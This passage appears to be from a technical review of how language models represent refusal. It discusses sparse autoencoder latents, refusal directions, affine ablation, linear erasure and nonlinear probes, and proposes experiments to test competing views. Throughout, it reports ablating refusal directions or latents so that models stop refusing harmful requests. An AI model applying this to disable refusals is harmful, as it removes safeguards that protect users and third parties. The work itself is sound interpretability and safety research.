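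The several-directions view would be correct if harmfulness could also produce refusal without passing through that direction, or if different kinds of request used different decision directions. Neither the stages themselves nor the number of components involved is enough to determine whether the view is correct.

They do create a problem for the usual extracted vector. If it combines recognition with the decision to refuse, ablating it changes two stages at once. Both stages could be real even though the vector is not a single unit of the computation. The vector could then be a by-product of extraction even if the decision is a single feature.

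To find out, researchers could apply the blocking test to the decision direction. They would copy the information about harm from a harmful prompt into a harmless one while holding the component along the decision direction at its original value at every later layer and token. If refusal no longer increased, the effect of harmfulness would depend on that direction, as the single-feature view predicts. If refusal still increased, the model would have at least one other route from harmfulness to refusal.

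## What sparse autoencoders can decide

An extracted refusal vector may combine recognition of harm, the decision to refuse and the subject matter of the prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a kind of dictionary network, might separate these parts. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied one to vectors for unsafe content. Such an analysis could show that two vectors pointing in different directions affect refusal through the same few dictionary vectors.

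### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of values z, one for each unit, or latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's dictionary vector w and adds up the results:

z = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = c + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

Training sets the matrix W, the constants b and c, and the dictionary vectors. The function σ sets most latents to zero. A common choice, JumpReLU, keeps a latent's value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. The dictionary has many more vectors than the activation has dimensions. The SAEs that Joad and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B have 16,384 latents per layer, while the residual stream has 3,584 dimensions.

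He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the quantity that training minimises:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the use of many latents. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3.4, 3.7). The first two vectors together rebuild it exactly. Five times the third gives (3, 4), which uses one latent instead of two but leaves an error of (0.4, −0.3). The squared length of that error is 0.25, so the one-latent version has the lower total penalty if λ is above 0.25.

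The error x − x̂ is called the remainder, and remainders of similar size can contain different amounts of the information that later layers use. He et al. measured how much of the variation in the activations their SAEs captured, and how well the model predicted text when x̂ replaced x. In Qwen3 1.7B, allowing more active latents hardly changed the variation captured but generally improved the predictions.

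### Choosing the refusal latents

The dictionary comes without labels, so researchers need a rule for deciding which latents concern refusal. Joad and colleagues use firing rates, where a latent fires if its value is above zero:

score(j) = (share of refused harmful prompts on which j fires) − (share of answered benign prompts on which j fires)

A latent that fires on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones scores 0.75. The score contrasts refused prompts with answered ones, as the difference-in-means vector does, so a latent that detects harm can score as high as one that produces refusal.

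He et al. look for latents that fire often and strongly on the words of a refusal. Adding these latents steered Qwen3 models towards refusing. But a latent that responds to refusal text after it has been written may not have helped cause the refusal.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, selected latents by their causal effect. In each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took the ten latents whose dictionary vectors were most similar to the refusal direction. They then used gradients to estimate how much each affected the first word of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest effects.

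The rules select sets of latents with different effects. Without the similarity filter, the gradient estimates selected latents in Gemma for creativity and programming syntax. The rule closest to Joad and colleagues' selects latents by their difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppressing these latents did more general damage, cutting Gemma's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 62 to 23 percent. Suppressing the latents from the combined method lowered it to 60 percent.

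However, the similarity filter starts the search from latents close to the extracted vector, so it will miss a refusal mechanism perpendicular to that vector, such as the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues report. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of its starting direction.

### From harm latents to refusal latents

Yeo and colleagues repeated the selection for seven categories of harmful request. They treated the latents selected in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal latents, and the other selected latents as harm latents. Suppressing the harm latents reduced the activation of the refusal latents at the end of the prompt by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Suppressing a random set 100 times as large reduced it by 5 and 19 percent. Suppressing the harm latents also lowered the probability that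 the reply began with "I" by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random set.

This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' evidence that recognition of harm comes before the decision to refuse, and it traces part of the path between them. The labels are less certain than the path, because a latent that detects danger in general would appear in all seven categories and so count as a refusal latent. One of the refusal latents that Yeo and colleagues list for Llama is automatically described as "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict".

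The intervention was also unnatural because it multiplied the harm latents by a negative number, and these latents are never negative in an unedited model. The random set of latents only partly controls for this, because later layers may respond less to the directions of those latents.

No single latent closely resembled the refusal vector. The refusal latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 with it, and the harm latents 0.19. By the c² rule, ablating one dictionary vector with a cosine of 0.23 removes about 5 percent of the component along the refusal vector. These low cosines might mean that refusal has many parts, but an SAE can also split one direction among several latents.

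### Latents that switch on when others are suppressed

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) looked for sets of latents whose ablation stopped the same two models from refusing. The search found 2,538 latents in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Of these, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive on prompts for which the search had selected them. When the researchers left these inactive latents out, the number of prompts on which the ablation worked, out of 861, fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama, even though setting an inactive latent to zero should make no difference.

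Prakash and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Ablating the active latents changes the activations in later layers, which switches on other latents there that restore the refusal. Ablating an equal number of random active latents stopped refusal on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama, so the effect of the selected sets depended on which latents they contained, not just how many.

The dormant latents are less clearly reserves for refusal. In Llama, 74 percent of them became active on template tokens after the ablation, and about 97 percent of those fired on the marker that opens the text. Information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at that first marker is the same for every request. A latent that fires there is therefore responding to the ablation and not to harm in the request. Yeo and colleagues excluded this marker from their analysis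 because its activations are abnormally large.

In Gemma, the dormant latents fired on a wider range of tokens, and there is some direct evidence that they affect refusal. When Prakash and colleagues forced them on at the first marker, the model called meditation potentially harmful, and at a higher setting it said meditation was illegal and refused to answer. In Llama, the same test mostly produced broken text.

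Backup latents, if they are real, would complicate the tests of all three views. If a second group of latents takes over when the first is suppressed, ablating the first group may not stop refusal even though the model was using it. The second group could also be mistaken for a separate refusal mechanism, although the unedited model did not use it on those prompts.

### A shared core and a specialised tail

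Joad and colleagues ranked latents by firing-rate score in each of their 11 categories of refusal and kept the top 1,000 per category. At each of the three Gemma layers they examined, between 878 and 893 latents were on all 11 lists. They conclude that refusal has a reusable core and a tail of latents specific to a style or subject, such as professional disclaimers or short replies that the request makes no sense.

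The size of this core may be due in large part to the length of the lists. An SAE activates few latents per token, about 40 to 80 in those that Prakash and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B. Joad and colleagues examined one template token, which is identical in every prompt, so well under 1,000 latents may ever fire there. Latents that never fire all score exactly zero, and if they filled the rest of each list, the tie-breaking rule could put largely the same ones on all 11 lists, whatever the categories had in common. The overlap figures do not show how many of the 1,000 latents scored above zero.

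The ten highest-ranked latents in each category are more informative because Joad and colleagues tested their effects. They averaged the ten dictionary vectors and added the result to Gemma's activations. At the highest strength, the model refused 71 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 65 to 100 percent of the harmless ones, depending on the category. Random latents had much weaker effects. Some top latents recurred across categories, while others were specific to subjects such as harassment or to requests for audio transcription.

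A recurring latent may not mean the same thing each time. When a language model saw examples from the crime category, it labelled one latent as concerning malware and the exposure of private information. It labelled the same latent as concerning missing input when it saw the combined data, and requests to translate or transcribe attached media when it saw unsupported requests. The latent may respond to something these prompts share, or the labels may only reflect the examples the model saw. Prakash and colleagues found human labels no more dependable. Three annotators judged which kinds of harm each latent concerned, and their majority view was only 13 percent accurate when compared with the kinds that activated the latents.

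### How much agreement the selection guarantees

Joad and colleagues also tried to rebuild the 11 vectors from latents. For each prompt, they kept only the top-ranked refusal latents and added up their dictionary vectors, weighted by activation. The result had an average cosine similarity of between 0.85 and 0.97 with the category's difference-in-means vector. They take this as a sign that the vectors draw on largely the same features, even though they are geometrically distinct.

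Much of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. Each activation equals its reconstruction plus its remainder, so a difference-in-means vector is a weighted sum of dictionary vectors, like the earlier sum of concept vectors, plus a difference in remainders:

d = Δz₁w₁ + Δz₂w₂ + … + Δzₘwₘ + Δe

Here Δzⱼ is the difference in the average value of latent j between the two groups, and Δe is the difference in the average remainder. The latents with the highest scores fire much more often in one group than in the other, so they tend to have large values of Δz. The sum of their contributions should be close to d whenever the SAE is accurate and the list is long enough. The same procedure would probably also give high cosines if the two groups were prompts about cooking and prompts about sport.

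The agreement is not completely automatic, because a latent that fires on every prompt but more strongly on harmful ones scores zero, even though it may contribute a lot to d. The agreement would also be more informative if it needed only a few latents. Plotting the cosine against the number of latents, for refusal and for an unrelated contrast, would show how much of the agreement is specific to refusal.

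High cosines also do not mean that different vectors weight their shared latents in the same way. Two vectors can combine the same two perpendicular dictionary vectors, one with weights of 10 and 1 and the other with weights of 1 and 10. They share both latents, but their cosine is only 0.2. In Gemma, the vectors for humanizing requests and for XSTest have a cosine of 0.24, so if both use the same core latents, they must weight them very differently.

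### Latents compared with linear probes

If refusal latents isolate something the model uses, they might also detect harmful requests better than whole activations do. Yeo and colleagues trained one classifier on whole activations and another on their refusal latents alone, using plainly harmful and harmless requests. They then tested both on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. In Llama, the classifier trained on whole activations scored 3 percent, and the one trained on refusal latents scored 66 percent. In Gemma, the scores were 52 and 85 percent.

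These scores count "harmless" as the correct answer because the model did not refuse. But the requests were harmful, and Llama's whole-activation classifier identified 97 percent of them as such, compared with 34 percent for the classifier based on latents. The whole-activation classifier was therefore better at detecting harm, despite its lower score. The result still supports the separation of harm from refusal, because the refusal latents followed the model's behaviour when it did not refuse harmful requests. A simpler detector, the component r·x along the ordinary refusal vector, might have done the same, but Yeo and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

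Simple methods have mostly done better in studies with other targets. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes detect harmful intent in kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary linear ones, which is partly why the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. This does not contradict the result of Yeo and colleagues, who tested whether the model would refuse a request rather than whether the request was harmful.

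In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without SAEs on tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data. Two of the researchers add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines even in difficult conditions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) report that probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE features at recognising answerable questions. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompting steered models better than every method they tested that used internal representations, including SAEs.

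One exception is Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, the company's study of its own system for finding personal data. In that study, SAE probes generalised best from synthetic to real text.

None of these scores shows what a model uses in its computation. Harmful intent is a category that people defined, and a model may group requests differently. A contributor to the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that SAEs may capture the model's own concepts faithfully and still miss the ones people want. An SAE that detects harm poorly could therefore still contain good refusal latents. Researchers have to intervene on the latents to find out.

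### Splitting extracted vectors into parts

The formula for d makes a more decisive experiment possible. Researchers could take several extracted vectors and split each one into three parts:

d = d_refusal + d_topic + d_remainder

The first part is the sum of the refusal latents' contributions, the second is the sum of the contributions from the topic and format latents, and the third is Δe. To sort the latents, the researchers would need separate prompts in which refusal varies while topic and format stay fixed. They would then add each part separately to the activations on harmless requests. On refused requests, they would set the latents in each group to their average values on harmless requests, and set the remainder's component along Δe to its average on harmless requests.

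Gemma's vectors for hate speech and for unsupported requests make a good test case because their cosine is moderate, at 0.50. They might share a refusal part and differ in topic, or share a topic part and differ in refusal, and the interventions could show which.

| Result | Single-feature view | Several-directions view | By-product view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal latents alone | Reproduce most of the effect | Reproduce most of the effect | Have little effect beyond that of other latents |
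| Topic and format latents alone | Have little effect | Have little effect | May carry much of the effect |
| Remainder alone | Has little effect | Has little effect | May carry much of the effect |
| Two vectors at cosine 0.5 | Share the latents that do the work | Differ in at least some of the latents that do the work | Share no stable working set; it changes with the prompts or the method |

The single-feature and several-directions views differ mainly in the last row. To test between them, researchers could remove from the second vector every latent responsible for the first vector's effect on refusal, then add the remainder to the model's activations. If the single-feature view is right, refusal should hardly change.

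Topic latents could change refusal without being a by-product. Some of Yeo and colleagues' harm latents have descriptions that name particular subjects, and the harm latents act on refusal latents in later layers. The blocking test, which holds those later latents at their original values, would show whether the topic latents affect refusal separately or only through them.

An SAE may also split one direction among several nearly parallel latents. Two vectors could then be decomposed into different latents from the same group and appear to share nothing. Comparing the summed refusal parts, rather than the lists of latents, reduces this problem.

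### Seeds, remainders and the linear assumption

The dictionary an SAE learns depends partly on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights. About 35 percent of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Most of their tests used the output of one MLP in a small model, Pythia 160M, so the figure may differ for the residual stream of a chat model. The share of matching latents fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. A significant number of the unmatched latents fired more often on average than the ones that all nine SAEs had learned, so not all of them were marginal.

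Prakash and colleagues note this instability as a limitation of their results. A refusal latent found in one SAE might not appear in another training run.

The instability matters less for conclusions about groups of latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable latents have weak individual effects, but they reflect small subspaces that do recur, which each SAE divides differently. For example, one SAE might span a plane with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No latent in the first has a cosine above 0.71 with any latent in the second, although both pairs span the same plane.

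Even a close match in direction does not guarantee that two features have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have similar dictionary vectors and how many have the same effect on the output when ablated. It also reports that the share of pairs with the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

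SAEs also reconstruct the refusal direction imperfectly. Yeo and colleagues passed Gemma's refusal direction through SAEs trained on the base model, and the reconstruction had a cosine of 0.86 with the original, which means about 26 percent of its squared length lies off the original direction. Further training the SAEs on chat data raised the cosine to 0.98 and reduced that share to 4 percent. An experiment that uses the base-model SAEs and ignores the reconstruction error could leave a substantial part of the refusal direction unexplained.

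An SAE cannot test whether refusal is linear, because its decoder approximates every activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, even when a feature follows a curve. A circular feature, like the one for days of the week, would appear as several latents, each active on part of the circle. A large reconstruction error might be a sign of nonlinear structure, but a dictionary that is too small or poorly trained would also produce one.

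### Controls for a convincing result

A decomposition of refusal vectors would be convincing if it included the following controls:

- **Separate prompts.** Researchers choose the latents on one set of prompts, extract the vectors from a second and measure refusal on a third.
- **An unrelated contrast.** They repeat the whole procedure with two groups of harmless prompts, to find out how much agreement the method produces by itself.
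- **Matched random latents.** They compare the refusal latents with random active ones that disturb the model's predictions on harmless prompts equally.
- **A preserved remainder.** They add the original remainder back after editing the latents, as Prakash and colleagues do. Joad and colleagues' ablation replaces the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, so it discards the remainder as well.
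- **Ordinary activity.** They check that the latents are active when the unedited model refuses, and they analyse the first token separately.
- **Several dictionaries.** They repeat the experiment with SAEs that differ in seed and size, and compare the summed parts and their effects.
- **A simple baseline.** They test whether the refusal latents explain anything that the component along the original vector does not.

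## What nonlinear probes can decide

Researchers can train a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, to look for a nonlinear function of the activation that refusal depends on. Sparse autoencoders cannot show whether refusal depends on such a function. If the probe still predicts refusal after researchers remove the refusal direction, the activations contain relevant information that the direction does not capture. That information may concern harm rather than refusal, and the model may not use it.

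### Nonlinear functions and multi-dimensional ones

A function can be nonlinear and still depend on only one direction. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed across prompts with mean 0 and variance 1. Three possible refusal scores are:

- x₁, which is linear and depends on one direction
- tanh(3x₁), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, which is nonlinear but still depends only on x₁
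- x₁x₂, which depends on both directions and is positive when the coordinates have the same sign.

A linear probe can detect the first two scores but not the third, which depends on their product. Prompts with a positive product lie along one diagonal, on both sides of zero, and prompts with a negative product lie the same way along the other diagonal. Both groups therefore have a mean of (0, 0), so no weighted sum of the coordinates is higher on average in one group than in the other.

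The gradient of a score f, written ∇f, lists how fast f changes with each coordinate. Its outer product with itself is the matrix of all products of its entries. The average gradient outer product over many prompts is

M = average of ∇f ∇fᵀ

The rank of M is the number of independent directions along which f varies:

| Score | Gradient | Rows of M | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 |
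| tanh(3x₁) | (3 − 3tanh²(3x₁), 0) | (1.57, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | (x₂, x₁) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 |

In the last row, the entries equal to 1 are the averages of x₂² and x₁², and the zeros are the average of x₁x₂.

The rank does not show whether a linear probe would work. The score x₁² also has rank 1, but a linear probe cannot detect it. The rank is also not the number of mechanisms. Suppose two separate parts of a model write x₁ and x₂. If the score is their sum, the gradient is always (1, 1) and the rank is 1. If the score is whichever coordinate is larger, the gradient is (1, 0) on some prompts and (0, 1) on others, so the rank is 2.

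A linear probe has the same gradient at every activation, so its M has rank 1 however the model represents refusal. Only a nonlinear probe can give a higher rank. Noise in real data usually adds many small dimensions to M, so researchers look at its eigenvectors, perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly the probe's score varies along them.

### A kernel method applied to Qwen models

Thomas Winninger used this quantity in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* to look for refusal subspaces in Qwen2.5 7B and four Qwen3 reasoning models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. His method trains a kernel classifier, which scores a new activation by its distance from the training activations. It then computes M for that classifier and uses M to redefine distance, giving more weight to differences along the most important directions. After several rounds, it takes the top eigenvectors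 of M as the candidate refusal directions.

If the method started only from the weights of a linear probe, M would have rank 1, and later rounds could never add a second direction. Winninger therefore starts from both the probe weights and the directions along which the activations vary most.

Ablating more of these directions generally suppressed more refusals in the larger models, while ablating random directions did not, except in the smallest model. But when Winninger left out the first direction, the remaining ones were much less effective. He also added each of the top five directions to the activations of Qwen3 8B on harmless prompts. The first induced refusal. The second did so on some prompts, but soon made the output break down. The third and fourth had no meaningful effect, and the fifth never induced refusal. So only the first direction clearly meets both conditions for a refusal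 direction. Winninger does not know whether this asymmetry comes from an error in his implementation or from the shape of the subspace.

A nonlinear feature could produce a similar asymmetry, because M does not record the sign of the gradient. For the score x₁x₂, the gradient along x₂ is x₁, which is positive on half the prompts and negative on the other half. M ranks x₂ as highly as x₁, but adding a fixed amount of x₂ raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others, while ablating x₂ sets the score to 0 on every prompt. If refusal depended on such a product, ablating the second direction alone should work, but Winninger's results give little support for that.

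The classifier also learned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than refused from answered ones, so some of its directions may represent harm. It was trained on paired prompts in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. Linear probes on Qwen3 8B were over 95 percent accurate on a narrower, mostly English dataset but did much worse on this one. Winninger compares the probes with Llama Guard 3, which correctly classified 91 percent of the English pairs and about 82 percent of the multilingual ones, and concludes that refusal needs nonlinear methods in varied settings.

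However, Llama Guard is a separate language model that reads the whole prompt, whereas the probe receives one activation from Qwen and learns from a few hundred examples. The gap could come from any of these differences. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations would be more informative.

### Maps of harmful and harmless prompts

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, also argue that refusal is nonlinear and multi-dimensional. They studied six Llama, Bloom and Qwen models with up to about 3 billion parameters. They made low-dimensional maps of the models' activations using PCA, which is linear, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are nonlinear and designed to keep similar activations close together.

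They then measured how well each map separated harmful from harmless prompts, on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. At each model's best layer, the scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA, −0.60 to −0.73 with t-SNE, and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP.

These scores do not show that a linear probe would have failed. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they separate the two groups. Suppose harmful prompts are at 1 and harmless ones at −1 on one coordinate, while a second coordinate varies by 10 in both groups. The first principal component is then the second coordinate, on which the groups overlap completely, although a linear probe could separate them perfectly using the first coordinate. The nonlinear maps preserve neighbours better than distances, so they can also make clusters look more compact and distinct than they are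 in the original activations.

Hildebrandt and colleagues found smaller clusters among the harmful prompts and suggest that these reflect finer features, but the clusters could instead reflect the prompts' subjects. In the smallest Qwen model, PCA separated the groups best in the first of 24 layers, where the model has done little processing, so the separation may reflect wording more than refusal. The researchers did not train probes or intervene on the clusters, so their results do not rule out any of the three views.

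### Refusal as an affine function

Ordinary ablation can fail even if refusal depends on a single direction. It sets the component along r to 0, which makes sense only if 0 means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that it often does not, because typical activations can be far from zero. They measure the component from a reference point x₀ instead:

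s(x) = r·(x − x₀)

A function of this form, with a constant as well as a weighted sum, is called affine. With the mean activation on harmless prompts as x₀, their intervention is

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·x₀) + αd

At α = 0, the component along r equals the harmless mean, and at α = 1 it equals the harmful mean. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ordinary ablation left the harmful mean at (2.24, −1.68). The affine version with α = 0 moved it to (2, −2), which is the harmless mean.

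Marshall and colleagues tested an affine version of ablation on ten models. In RWKV v5, a recurrent network, ordinary ablation produced nonsense, but the affine version produced coherent text. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate at a given steering coefficient α depended less on the prompt than it did with activation addition. The control was still imperfect, because harmful and harmless prompts gave nearly the same refusal rates at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5 rather than at the expected 0 and 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed or that ablation may not remove all the information about refusal.

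The gradient of an affine function is constant, so M still has rank 1. The affine account therefore refines the single-feature view by adding a reference point to the direction. It also means that incoherent output after ablation is weak evidence that refusal needs more dimensions, because ablation may have set the component along that direction to an unsuitable value.

### What linear erasure guarantees

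Whether ablation leaves any information for a linear probe depends on the group means. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that if two groups have the same mean activation, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. A loss measures the probe's error, and it is convex if the loss at the average of several probe scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is convex.

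Write L(s, z) for the loss when the probe gives score s to a prompt with label z, and μ_z for the mean activation of prompts with that label. A linear probe's score is w·x + b, so its average score for the group is w·μ_z + b. Convexity then gives

average of L(w·x + b, z) over group z ≥ L(w·μ_z + b, z)

If the two means are equal, the score on the right is the same for both groups, so giving every prompt that score would do at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear probe beats the constant guess under cross-entropy.

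The means differ only along the difference-in-means direction, so ablating it makes them equal, and the result applies to the ablated activations. LEACE, a more general method, finds the smallest change to the activations that equalises the means. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing the direction is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. In early trials by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE did not make control over refusal more consistent and often made it worse.

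The guarantee applies to convex loss but not to accuracy. Suppose that on some coordinate, three quarters of the refused prompts are at 1 and the rest are at −3, while three quarters of the answered prompts are at −1 and the rest are at 3. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a trained linear probe outputs a constant. But a threshold at 0 classifies 75 percent of the prompts correctly.

It also applies only to the layer and token position where the means are equal, and only to the prompts used to compute them. Later layers can create a new difference between the means from what remains. On new prompts, sampling error leaves part of the original difference. With 128 prompts per group in Gemma 2 9B, the earlier estimate of a noise ceiling near 0.98 implies that ablation leaves about 14 percent of the length of the true difference.

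### Why repeated probing does not count dimensions

One way to estimate how many dimensions refusal has is to train a linear probe, remove its weight vector from the activations, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes fail. The number of rounds depends on how the probes choose their weights, so it may not equal the number of refusal dimensions.

In the earlier comparison of estimators, the difference in means was (2, 1) and LDA gave the weights (0.5, 4). Removing the LDA direction leaves a mean difference of about (1.85, −0.23), 83 percent as long as the original. A second probe can therefore succeed even though the groups differed along only one line. Removing the difference in means instead would have left nothing for a linear probe to find.

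Belrose and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy when they removed part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model. With 18 categories, 20 rounds of probing removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed all the linear information by deleting 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories. For two groups, such as refused and answered prompts, removing one dimension is always enough.

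That single dimension does not support the single-feature view either, because two means always differ along one line, however many features produce the difference. Suppose a model has two refusal directions and each kind of harmful prompt activates only one. Equal numbers of the two kinds have a mean of (1, 1), so the direction to ablate is (1, 1)/√2:

| Prompt | Before ablation | After ablation |
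|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first kind | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Harmful, second kind | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After ablation, the harmful and harmless means are both (0, 0), and a linear probe fails to separate the groups. A nonlinear probe that squares the coordinates still separates them perfectly.

A linear probe would also succeed again if it were trained to distinguish harmless prompts from only one kind of harmful prompt. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in image models, where an attribute that LEACE had removed overall could still be detected within subgroups. Tests of refusal should therefore include probes trained separately for each subject or category of request.

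### Erasing the direction and probing what remains

In a better test, researchers would erase the difference-in-means direction, train a nonlinear probe on what remains, and then intervene on whatever the probe finds. They would need separate sets of prompts for computing the direction, training the probe and testing it, with the first set large enough to keep sampling error small. Ideally, they would compare refused and answered requests that match in subject and harmfulness, since a probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts may only learn to detect harm.

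Researchers could set the component along the refusal direction to the same value for every prompt at the chosen layer and token, then train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the resulting activations. If both probes predicted refusal equally well on new prompts, fixing the component probably left some of the linear difference in place. If only the nonlinear probe succeeded, the remaining activations would contain information about refusal that does not appear as a difference in mean activations.

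A flexible probe can also succeed because it can learn almost any grouping of the prompts, and random labels help measure this. If each prompt gets its own random label, the test measures only memorisation, because nothing about a new prompt reveals its label. A harder control assigns a random label to each subject, so prompts about cars and medicine might form one group and prompts about banking and weapons the other. Researchers then test the probe on new prompts about the same subjects. An accuracy of 90 percent on refusal would mean little if the probe also reached 85 percent on these arbitrary groups, but much more if it reached only 55 percent.

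Even with this control, a nonlinear probe may combine information that the model keeps separate. For example, an activation might encode the subject of a request along one direction and the user's intent along another. A probe could learn that a certain combination of the two predicts refusal, even if the model never computes that combination and refuses for another reason.

### Why interventions need limits too

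Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that intervening on the probe's output does not solve this problem if the intervention can use any nonlinear function. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. An invertible function, the alignment map, converts an activation into new coordinates, one of which should correspond to a variable in the algorithm. Researchers replace that coordinate with its value from another input, convert the result back into an activation, and check whether the network's output changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm.

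Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if there is no limit on the map. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so a complex enough map can identify the input from its activation and calculate the algorithm's variable itself. Mapping back can then give whichever activation produces the required output. This goes further than the subspace illusion, because the map can perform the whole calculation.

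Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose weights were still random. On the task of choosing between two names, which these models could not solve, the interventions matched the proposed algorithm 100 percent of the time. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map therefore provides information beyond its success rate. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem only by assuming that the features are linear.

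Direct evidence for a nonlinear refusal feature is hard to interpret because the effect may come from the map used to find the feature rather than from the model. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports that a nonlinear map onto one coordinate controlled refusal in two models, while a linear map trained in the same way had little effect. A linear map could also have controlled a feature that depends on only one direction, such as tanh(3x₁). Kim's coordinate, if the model computes it at all, is therefore more likely to be a single value that depends on several directions, such as x₁x₂. Researchers could test whether the map produces the effect by training it to make refusal follow an arbitrary grouping of prompts. If that worked equally well, the original result would be weak evidence that the model has a nonlinear refusal feature.

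In the erase-then-probe test, the safer option is to use the nonlinear probe only to find candidate directions and then edit them linearly. Researchers would compute M for the probe, take its top eigenvectors, and swap the components along those directions between a refused prompt and a similar prompt that the model answered. Using values from real prompts also avoids the problem of signs, because each component can move up or down. As a control, they would swap the components along an equal number of other directions that vary as much.

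As in the blocking test, the researchers would hold the component along the original refusal direction at its normal value in every later layer and at every later token. The predictions are:

| Result | Single-feature view | Several-directions view | By-product view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the remainder | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Nonlinear probe on the remainder | May succeed by detecting harm or subject matter | Succeeds if other refusal directions vary between the prompts | May succeed, but on features that change with the contrast set |
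| Replacing what the probe found | Has little effect on refusal | Changes refusal | Has no stable effect across contrast sets |

The first row cannot distinguish the views, because ablation makes the means equal whatever the model does. The second row is weak evidence, because the nonlinear probe could succeed under any of the views. Only the replacement part of the experiment can distinguish them, provided that the researchers repeat it with several contrast sets.

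A failed nonlinear probe would favour the single-feature view, but only for the layer and token tested. The probe may also fail because it is too simple or was trained on too few examples. Belrose and colleagues note that activations could in principle contain encrypted information that no practical probe could recover. They conjecture that, in general, no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging the rest of the activation.
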